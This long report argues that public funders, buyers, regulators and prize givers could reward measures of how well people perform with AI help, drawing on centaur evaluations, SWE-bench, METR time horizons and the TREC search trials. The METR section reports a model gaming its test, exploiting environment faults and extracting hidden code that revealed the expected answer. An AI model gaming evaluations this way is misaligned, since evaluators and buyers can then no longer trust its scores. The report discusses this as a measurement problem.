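# How public institutions could make assistive measures of AI progress count

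## Assistive metrics and the institutions that could require them

An assistive metric measures how well people perform a task with an AI system's help, while an autonomy benchmark scores what an AI system completes with no person taking part. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses will make fewer mistakes with a new program needs an assistive metric, but a firm that plans to hand a job over entirely to an AI system needs an autonomy benchmark.

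Most of the familiar scores come from autonomy benchmarks. Testers commonly leave people out, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) observe in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, and count exam questions answered or software faults repaired. Some report a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Even a test about teamwork can leave people out. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents through simulated working days in 60 occupations, with language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots) playing all the colleagues. The best agent solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 50.0% of them every time. These figures describe the agent's performance and don't show how much better an office worker would do with its help.

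Developers rarely have to publish an assistive metric, and producing one takes time and recruited participants. Whether such measures count therefore depends partly on outside bodies that can attach consequences to a score, for example through buying, funding, licensing, rating or giving awards.

### One task scored both ways

A person who feels unwell at home has to work out what might be wrong and whether to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, scored this task both ways. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

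For the autonomy score, the team gave three language models the full text of each scenario, and the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. For the assistive score, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned most of them to discuss a scenario with one of the same models. These participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in a control group, whose members could use an internet search or any other method they would normally use. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases. Participants using the models did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

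The transcripts explain some of the loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message lacked some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a current model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but its exam results would not show whether it had. In several of the scenarios, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

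### The centaur evaluation

Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposed a general form for tests of this sort, which they call a centaur evaluation. A person and an AI system do a task jointly, through a set interface and under a set scoring rule. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a player and a program competing as one side. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that researchers improve what they measure, so a field that measures only how well machines do human tasks will get better at replacing people than at helping them.

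The project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what the designer of such a test has to settle. The first decision is who takes part, with what training, and whether developers may bring their own testers or must accept people from a common pool. The designer must also specify what the person and the model can each see and do, and how they hand in the work. The scoring rule covers the result and, if the designer wishes, the time and computing spent on it. An assistive metric need not be a percentage of right answers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports an experiment with paid workers whose bonus depended on expert graders. People with access to a model earned 81% more per minute than people without one, and their work was better by 0.34 standard deviations.

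Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow a production function from economics to make the trade-offs explicit. For a given model,

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the performance of the team, K is the budget of computing or of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and L is minutes of human time. K plays the part of capital and L the part of labour. Setting either to zero gives a baseline: f(0, L) is the person alone and f(K, 0) is the AI alone.

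Three further quantities follow from the function.

- Uplift is the team's score minus the score of the same kind of person working without the AI: f(K, L) − f(0, L). The Stanford page also applies the word in the other direction, to the AI's gain from having a person involved, but the person's gain is what an assistive metric is about.
- Synergy is the team's score minus the better of person alone and AI alone: f(K, L) − max[f(0, L), f(K, 0)]. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, draw the same line, with "human augmentation" as their name for positive uplift.
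- The marginal value of human time is the change in the team's score for one more minute of the person's attention, ∂f/∂L.

### A worked example

Suppose that a person working alone scores 55 on some test, and that two models are on offer.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 70 | 74 | 19 | 4 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 82 | 27 | 22 |

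Model A beats model B by ten points on an autonomy benchmark, but B wins by eight when a person works with each model. B also leads on uplift, 27 points to 19, and on synergy, 22 to 4. The person could have gained 15 of A's 19 points of uplift just by copying its answers.

Which model to buy depends on how much human time the buyer has. Suppose the joint scores come from 30 minutes of the person's work, and each score rises in a straight line from its value at zero minutes. Each minute of human time then adds about 0.13 points with A and 0.73 points with B, and the two models tie at just under 17 minutes. A is the better choice for a buyer who can spare five minutes a task, and B for one who can spare half an hour. Real curves will bend, most likely flattening as human time increases, so a buyer learns more from joint scores at several values of L than from a single one.

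Synergy is a flawed target because it penalises a model for performing well alone. Suppose a model C scores 55 alone and 79 with the person. Its synergy is 24, two points above B's, although the person gets a worse result with C than with B. A developer paid according to synergy could therefore raise the figure by making the product weaker. Uplift avoids this problem because, for any one group of people, it subtracts the same baseline from every joint score and so ranks models exactly as the joint score does. But uplift does not show whether the person contributed anything, so an institution that cares about that needs all three raw scores.

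### Whether real rankings come apart

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three scores for 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. Its lead fell to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot for help, and to 5 among people who first tried the question themselves. Across questions, the AI's solo accuracy correlated with the joint accuracy at only about 0.45. If the underlying accuracies had been identical, the correlation would have been at least 0.88.

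The data on people thus support a shrinking gap better than a reversal. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, August 2026), a working paper, reports the clearest reversals, but they need a large qualification. It tests each model in two roles on seven real-world work tasks. In automation mode the model produces the finished work itself, and in augmentation mode it writes guidance for a standard "worker", which then produces the work. A panel of language models judged the results blind, in pairs, against a rubric for each task, and the researchers ran everything ten times. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the winner at automation lost at augmentation on five of the seven tasks. Guidance often made the results worse. On three tasks the unaided worker outranked every assisted one, and only one model's guidance beat no guidance on average.

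The assisted "worker" in CentaurBench is a weaker language model, not a person, so by the definitions above CentaurBench is not a centaur evaluation and its results are not an assistive metric. It does show that doing a job well and briefing a weaker performer well are different abilities. How far this result carries over to people is unknown, and earlier work gives reason for caution. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the real participants had, and their results only weakly tracked those of the real participants.

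Synergy is harder to find than uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Models have become much stronger since 2023, so the second case should now be the more common one. Freestyle chess is the usual example given for the claim that human help eventually becomes worthless.

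Test design accounts for some of that poor average, because most of the studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same literature, tentatively reports higher synergy in experiments that told people afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when people got this feedback and with negative synergy when they did not.

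Task selection can push the result the other way. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 computer science students and recent graduates solve programming problems with and without a coding assistant. The participants solved 18.89% of the problems alone and 31.11% with the assistant, which solved 0.67% by itself. That is a synergy of about 12 points. But the researchers had included a problem type only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its instances and other leading models at most 10%, so the AI's solo score was bound to be close to zero. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues expect some of the problems to stop needing a person as coding agents improve.

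### The price of including people

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for assistive metrics in a second position paper, *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that tests of solo performance steer research towards substitutes for human labour, which is likely to increase inequality and reduce human influence. Such tests also miss abilities that a good partner needs, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adjusting to what the user already knows, and leaving the user better able to do the work unaided. The paper points out that evaluators who worry about misuse already test people and AI together. They ask how much a model helps a would-be attacker, which is what AI safety institutes measure in uplift trials.

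Kulveit and colleagues do not want to abolish autonomy benchmarks. They propose three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks, fast and cheap, screen every model for basic capability.
2. Simulated people stand in for users while developers try out designs for collaboration.
3. Real participants test the systems that are close to deployment, or set a baseline in a new field.

The obvious objection is that studies with people cost more than automated tests, which a developer can rerun overnight. Such studies need ethical approval, recruitment and supervision, and their results are noisier. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the field can share platforms and standard test environments, that it can recruit participants in large numbers as crowdsourcing platforms and commercial recruiters for clinical trials already do, and that only a few systems ever need the third tier.

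The reply about cost is persuasive for simple tasks. Chang and colleagues paid a base rate of $5 to each of the 650 people in their main study, or $3,250 in all before bonuses, fees and pilots. Studies that need surgeons or senior engineers to work for days would cost far more, and the paper offers little for them beyond the hope of shared infrastructure. Delay is a harder problem than cost, because developers change their models faster than anyone can recruit a new panel.

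That makes the scheme depend heavily on the simulated people in its middle tier, which is its weakest part. Kulveit and colleagues concede that present simulations probably understate human bias, fatigue and variety, and would use them only for screening. Simulators can improve. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their own data and raised its correlation with real joint accuracy by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen, but this took thousands of real conversations. Cheap assistive testing with simulated people may therefore have to wait until somebody has paid for a lot of testing with real people.

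As a first step, Kulveit and colleagues suggest a test that uses real bugs from open-source software and compares four conditions: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working simultaneously, and the two taking turns. Testers would record the number of bugs fixed, the time taken, how often people rightly accepted or overrode the AI, and whether their unaided skill rose or fell afterwards. The test is still a proposal, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared".

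### Who holds a lever

Seven kinds of institution could move assistive metrics from position papers into practice. A research funder can pay for a shared test and make an assisted score a condition of its grants. A government buyer can refuse products that lack an assisted score. A standards body can specify the test procedure so that two laboratories testing the same product get comparable scores. A regulator can withhold permission to sell a product. A rating body can publish scores where customers will see them, even if the developer objects. A prize giver can offer money and recognition to the best human-machine team. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can run the trials itself.

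These powers often work together. A standard has little force until a buyer or regulator adopts it, and a regulator can hardly require a score that nobody has defined. Five questions help identify which powers could work in practice.

1. Is the measure defined well enough to compute? Terms still shift from one team to the next. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report under the heading of synergy a gain of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, but the figures are gains over the person alone, which is uplift. Helping may also be a vaguer idea than replacing. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), two people ranked the kinds of work that various benchmark questions bear on; their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 when they thought of AI doing the work and 0.59 when they thought of AI assisting with it.

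2. Who can demand it? A legislature may have given a body the power to require a test, or the body may have only its own purchases and grants to bargain with. Some have neither and must rely on developers to volunteer.

3. What follows from a bad score? A product may lose its licence, a contract or some customers. If the only result is a line in a technical report, a developer has little reason to spend money on raising the number.

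4. Does the score track results in real use? The participants in the medical study were acting out a written scenario and were not ill. People with a real pain and a doctor's telephone number to hand may behave differently, and only a follow-up in ordinary use can settle how differently.

5. How is it gamed? A developer can pick tasks that suit the product, or compare the assisted group with people who have poor tools. The choice of testers offers a subtler route. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI has nothing to do with how well they perform alone. A developer allowed to bring its own testers could recruit people of average ability who happen to be gifted at working with chatbots, and report an uplift that ordinary customers will never see.

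## Coding benchmarks and time horizons: what the market rewards

Developers publish autonomy scores without being asked, and an institution that wants assistive metrics has to compete with those scores for attention. Two especially prominent ones have been SWE-bench, which counts the faults an AI system repairs in real software, and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### SWE-bench and its successors

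Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. They took each problem from an issue (a written report of a fault or missing feature) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code to resolve the issue. It gets credit only if the new code passes every hidden test. Some tests fail on the old code and check that the issue is fixed, while others check that the change has broken nothing else.

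Many of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI took 1,699 of them and had three software engineers review each one. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then routinely reported their scores when launching models, and the best score reached 80.9% by early 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct code. One required a function name that the issue never mentioned, so a programmer who chose a different name would fail. The 82 flawed problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a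 model could score at most 83.6%, and the leading score was already close to that.

Some of the answers had also appeared in models' training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, including models from its competitors Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and it recommended a newer set called SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

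The replacements, SWE-bench Pro and GDPval, are also autonomy benchmarks, in which no person works alongside the model. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from it word for word. The company also points to its own GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the finished work.

These tests still required human labour. Engineers did 5,097 separate readings for the 2024 review alone, and at least 828 more for the later audit. Developers will evidently pay for expert time when a score matters to them, which weakens the objection that assistive testing costs too much.

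### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.)
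2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic function:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) equals one half, which is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

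Horizon estimates therefore depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) estimates that reasonable alternative curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. It is often misread as the length of time an AI can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than two hours for what METR counts as a two-hour task.

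In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, because going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that rate, and the METR update came 20 months after March 2025.

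Measurement has become harder as the horizon has grown. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that estimates above that length were unreliable. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, none of which METR endorsed: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

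The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

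The graph has become famous despite this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case for AI's importance. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion, based on anecdotes, that the graph has influenced large investments. Time horizons have an obvious appeal to investors because they express a technical result in hours of skilled labour.

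METR could produce an assistive metric from much of the same material. It already pays skilled people to do the tasks alone, which gives it a baseline for measuring uplift. If it also timed similar people working with each model, it could publish the hours saved alongside the time horizon.

### What developers report at a launch

The opening sections of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, name ten benchmarks, including very hard mathematics problems (where the model scored 98%), a set of abstract puzzles (99.9%) and a test of exploiting security flaws (100%). OpenAI describes none of the ten as involving a human participant. Even the claim about saving time comes from a simulation, in which the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

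When Anthropic launched its newest models in November, it reported in the introduction to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that testers found them clearer communicators than earlier versions. An assistive metric could measure each claim, but the introduction gives no score for either. The opening parts of both posts therefore contain no human-assisted scores.

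Press coverage gives developers little reason to change this. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) opened with record benchmark scores and a 20% price cut. A reporter can compare those figures with last month's in a few minutes, but no similar series of assistive scores exists.

### Benchmarks as incentives

Economists use principal-agent models to study how one party can motivate another when it can reward only what it measures. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* applies such a model to AI testing. The principal is a benchmark designer, who publishes a score that is a weighted sum of results on test items. The agent is a laboratory that wants a high score but dislikes effort and risk.

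The results on the items are

y = Aa + ε

where a is the laboratory's effort on each training activity, A describes how much each activity improves each item, and ε is random noise. The laboratory puts its effort where the weighted score rises most for the cost. Expected results then equal Mv, where v is the list of weights and M is a matrix with larger entries for items that are cheaper to improve.

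The designer wants the weights that do society the most good, after subtracting the cost of the effort and the burden of risk on the laboratory. For a single item, the best weight is

v* = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply the laboratory can improve it, r is the laboratory's dislike of risk, and s is the variance of the noise. An item deserves more weight if it is valuable, easy to improve and precisely measured.

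This is a problem for assistive metrics, because studies with people are noisy. Suppose a scoreboard has one autonomy item and one assistive item, which depend on separate training activities and have independent noise. Let x and r equal 1 for both. The autonomy item has a value of 1 and a variance of 0.1, so its best weight is 0.91. The assistive item is worth twice as much to society but has a variance of 3, so its best weight is only 0.5. If the testers recruit six times as many participants, and all the noise comes from differences between participants, the variance falls to 0.5 and the best weight rises to 1.33. A funder can therefore make an assistive score a better incentive by paying for larger studies, without changing what the score measures.

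In the example, leaving assistance off the scoreboard gives it a weight of zero, so it attracts no effort and people get no extra help from the model. In practice, some training improves both kinds of performance, so assistance may improve as a by-product. In the ChatBench data, GPT-4o's lead over a weaker model was much smaller once people used the two models, which suggests that this by-product can be much smaller than the main effect.

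The paper uses its theory to audit OLMES, a collection of common multiple-choice tests. The audit drew on a survey that had asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. The test items seldom related to the kinds of work that the workers wanted improved, and the mathematics tests did especially badly. The audit is more a demonstration than a verdict on current practice, because it used models far smaller than commercial ones to estimate the cost of improvement and the noise, and because workers' wishes leave out the interests of patients, students and other customers.

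### Why the market may neglect workers' skills

A laboratory in this model cares only about its score, but a real developer also needs revenue. If employers bought whatever made their staff most productive, the need for sales would correct the incentives created by a bad measure. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give several reasons to doubt that employers do this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

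An employer may prefer automation because it weakens skilled workers' bargaining position. Suppose a product earns a surplus of $100 million, of which $40 million goes to workers whose knowledge the firm can't easily replace. Software that makes them replaceable lowers the surplus to $90 million but cuts the workers' share to $10 million. The owners receive $80 million instead of $60 million, so they gain from a technology that makes the firm less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

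Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. They build what their customers ask for, and the leading firms are already organised around selling automation. Start-ups that depend on those firms as platforms or buyers tend to follow them. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among computer scientists in which the field's highest goal is to build machines that are better than people at everything.

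Their evidence for the overall claim is thin. They acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much investment goes to each kind of AI, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. The argument about bargaining power is more persuasive, but it applies best to firms whose workers earn a large premium.

A high uplift score would not prove that a tool is pro-worker in their sense. They imagine a program that guides an untrained person through aircraft maintenance so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. Novices would show enormous uplift with this program, but the expertise of certified mechanics would lose value. They contrast it with an assistant that suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still needs experience to use it. An institution that wants to reward this kind of assistant would have to recruit trained mechanics as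 testers.

The paper offers nine policy directions. Four of them involve levers that could attach a consequence to an assistive score:

- **Health care and education.** Government insurance programmes paid 43% of US health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Public buyers can therefore ask for tools that support nurses and teachers.
- **AI expertise in government.** Officials with technical knowledge could set goals for such tools and write them into purchases. They could also change what public insurance pays for care from nurse practitioners who work with AI.
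- **Research grants.** The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and could direct some of it towards systems that collaborate well with people.
- **Competitive prizes.** Agencies could reward the best result instead of buying to a fixed specification.

The direction on workers' voice also involves regulation, since health and safety rules could limit the use of untested AI at work. The remaining four directions concern taxes, competition law, intellectual property and occupational licensing, and would change incentives without requiring anyone to measure assistance. None of the nine directions includes a test for telling a pro-worker tool from any other, so a buyer or funder who followed them would still need one.

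### The case for autonomy scores

Customers often want to hand a task over, and an autonomy score helps them decide whether they can. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. Few people would pay for a tool that made them better at these chores if they could buy one that did them instead. In the survey behind the OLMES audit, many workers also wanted AI to take over tedious parts of their jobs.

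Human time is also expensive. In the previous section's example, model A scored 70 alone, while model B scored 82 with half an hour of a person's work. If that person costs $60 an hour, the extra 12 points cost $30, or $2.50 each. A firm that processes routine invoices might reasonably decide they aren't worth the price, while a hospital could find them a bargain.

Delegation and assistance overlap, though. A shopkeeper who spends five minutes explaining her accounts to an AI system and gets back a correct tax return has received a lot of help. A centaur evaluation that allowed a little human time would measure that help. An autonomy benchmark doesn't measure whether she can explain the job properly and notice a mistake in the result.

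Those skills still matter at the end of 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with two developers' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A customer who relied on the longer figure when buying would need far more staff time for checking than expected.

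Autonomy scores also serve as safety warnings. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the test as part of the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities, in which the ability to complete software work alone counted towards a risk level. METR also prioritises evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, philanthropic funders pay for agent benchmarks partly because of those risks, and governments run their own autonomy tests. Institutions would do better to persuade developers to add assistive tests than to replace autonomy tests with them, because replacement would make a dangerous model harder to recognise.

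Firms may reply that they already track assistance. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its model Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with the model or tries to learn something. These data come from real use on a scale no experiment could match, but they don't measure how well users do. Because the index has no comparison group, it counts a conversation as augmentation even if the user ends up with a worse answer than a web search would have given.

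*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring results. The researchers, who work for the online freelance marketplace Upwork, built the benchmark from 322 jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers broke each job down into 5 to 20 criteria and marked submissions against them. The benchmark can score work by an AI agent alone or with a human partner.

Comparing the two results shows how much the AI gains from human help. Measuring uplift would also require a freelancer to do the same job without AI. The jobs are also simple and well defined, which favours automation. Still, UpBench shows that a company can have a commercial reason to study collaboration, since Upwork's business depends on clients continuing to hire people.

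## Research funders: the TREC search trials and grant conditions

A research funder can pay to measure assistance where no company has a commercial reason to do so. One way is the common task method, in which every team works on the same problem with the same data and an outside body scores the results.

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of trials of search software, began in 1992. It is a useful precedent because for most of its first decade it ran trials in which people searched with the competing systems, as well as its main trials, which were automatic.

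### How TREC worked

In 1990 a handful of companies and universities did most of the research on information retrieval, the science behind search engines, and they had no easy way to compare results. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted a much bigger one for its own research programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says DARPA asked it for about a million documents.

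Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built the collection, persuaded DARPA to share it with outsiders and proposed a workshop where teams could compare their methods. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) credits this step with turning a private research tool into a public trial. The first TREC used about 750,000 documents.

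The main task ran as follows:

1. NIST's assessors wrote about 50 topics a year. Each had a short title, a one-sentence description and a fuller account of what would count as relevant.
2. Each team ran its system on the topics and returned up to 1,000 documents for each, with the most promising first.
3. NIST merged the top of every team's list, most often the first 100 documents, into a pool. An assessor, usually the person who had written the topic, marked each document in the pool as relevant or not.
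4. A program compared each team's list with these judgments and computed a score.

The best-known score is average precision:

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k) × rel(k)

R is the number of relevant documents for the topic. For each position k in the list, rel(k) is 1 if the document there is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and P(k) is the share of the first k documents that are relevant. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system lists one first and another fourth but misses the other. The precision is 1 at the first position and 0.5 at the fourth, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5. The system's overall score is the mean of its average precision over all the topics.

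Reading the documents is the expensive part, and NIST had to pay for it only once. Anyone could then score a new system against the same judgments without hiring readers. A trial with human searchers doesn't offer this saving, because each new system needs new searches.

### What the trials were worth

Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International estimated TREC's return for NIST. They compared what had happened between 1991 and 2009 with an imagined history in which TREC never existed. Their main method was contingent valuation, which means asking people directly how much a resource is worth to them. They surveyed 404 researchers and based the estimate on the 93 in the United States. Twenty-eight of those 93 worked for companies that accounted for 58% of American companies' research spending in the field.

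The benefits came to $105 million for the organisations that responded and $153 million when extrapolated to the rest of the field. NIST, its partners and the participants had spent about $30 million. After discounting at 7% a year, the return was between $3.35 and $5.07 per dollar.

The figures rest on the respondents' own valuations, and nearly all of them had used TREC's materials, so they were the people most likely to value them. But the ratio leaves out any benefit to the public.

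To estimate the benefit to the public, Rowe and colleagues relied on the researchers' opinions and did not time any searches. They asked the researchers how much faster people could find things on the web in 2009 than in 1999, and how much of the improvement was due to TREC. The average answer to the second question was 32%, which led to an estimate that American internet users had saved up to 3.15 billion hours. The evidence that systems had improved on the test itself was much firmer. The team behind one system, SMART, raised its score on the main task by an average of 20% to 25% a year.

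### Putting people into the trials

TREC introduced its interactive track in 1994. According to *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval* (2024), the track's first aim was to compare people with automatic systems at routing, which means picking out relevant items from a stream of new documents. By 1997 the track had settled on a task in which people searched for as many different answers as they could find to a question, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. Searchers saved documents that contained answers, and their score, called instance recall, was the share of all known answers that those documents covered.

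The TREC search trials used something close to an assistive metric. Teams compared their experimental search system with a simpler control system, but nobody did the task without a search system, so the trials didn't measure uplift.

Searchers differ in skill and topics differ in difficulty, and either difference can swamp the effect of the software. The track dealt with this by using a Latin square, an arrangement that balances the combinations. Its smallest version has two searchers and two topics:

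| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | System A | System B |
| Searcher 2 | System B | System A |

Suppose each score is the sum of the searcher's skill (s₁ or s₂), the ease of the topic (t₁ or t₂) and the system's contribution (a or b). Subtracting B's two scores from A's gives

(s₁ + t₁ + a + s₂ + t₂ + a) − (s₁ + t₂ + b + s₂ + t₁ + b) = 2(a − b)

The effects of the searchers and topics cancel, which leaves twice the difference between the systems. Real trials also have random noise, so they need more people. NIST's *Interactive Track*, a set of slides, records that the minimum rose from eight searchers to 12. The cancellation also assumes that the effects simply add up. If system A suits one topic especially well, a trial with few topics will make it look better in general than it is.

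Comparing systems at different laboratories was harder still, because each laboratory recruited its own searchers. In 1997 the organisers gave every site the same control system so that they could compare each system's gain over the control. But comparing two systems this way involves four noisy averages instead of two, and every site has to use part of its searchers' time on a control that nobody is trying to improve.

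Nine sites tested 12 systems in this way on six topics and 210,158 articles from the Financial Times. Lagergren and Over (1998), in *Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites*, found that the choice of topic affected the results most. The systems differed significantly as a group, but no two systems differed significantly in a follow-up test.

The organisers then gave up on comparisons between sites. Over's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Report* explains that the shared design for 1998 supported comparisons only within a site, and *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report*, by Hersh and Over, describes the same restriction in 2000. A team could still learn whether its new system beat its old one, but unlike a team with an autonomy score, it could not show that it had beaten a rival.

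### Whether better scores helped searchers

The interactive track let researchers check whether systems with higher automatic scores were more useful to people. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000). They turned questions from earlier interactive trials into an automatic test and used it to compare formulas for ranking documents. The best formula, a version of a method called Okapi, scored 81% higher than a standard baseline.

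They then put both formulas behind an identical screen and recruited 24 searchers, half librarians and half graduate students. Each person searched on six new topics for 20 minutes each, using one formula for three topics and the other formula for the rest. Finally, the team reran the automatic test on the new topics.

| | Baseline | Okapi | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score, earlier topics | 0.213 | 0.385 | 81% |
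| Automatic score, new topics | 0.275 | 0.324 | 18% |
| Searchers' score, new topics | 0.33 | 0.39 | 18% |

The searchers' gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and Hersh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of test do not give the same results. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) counts this among the most important findings in its field.

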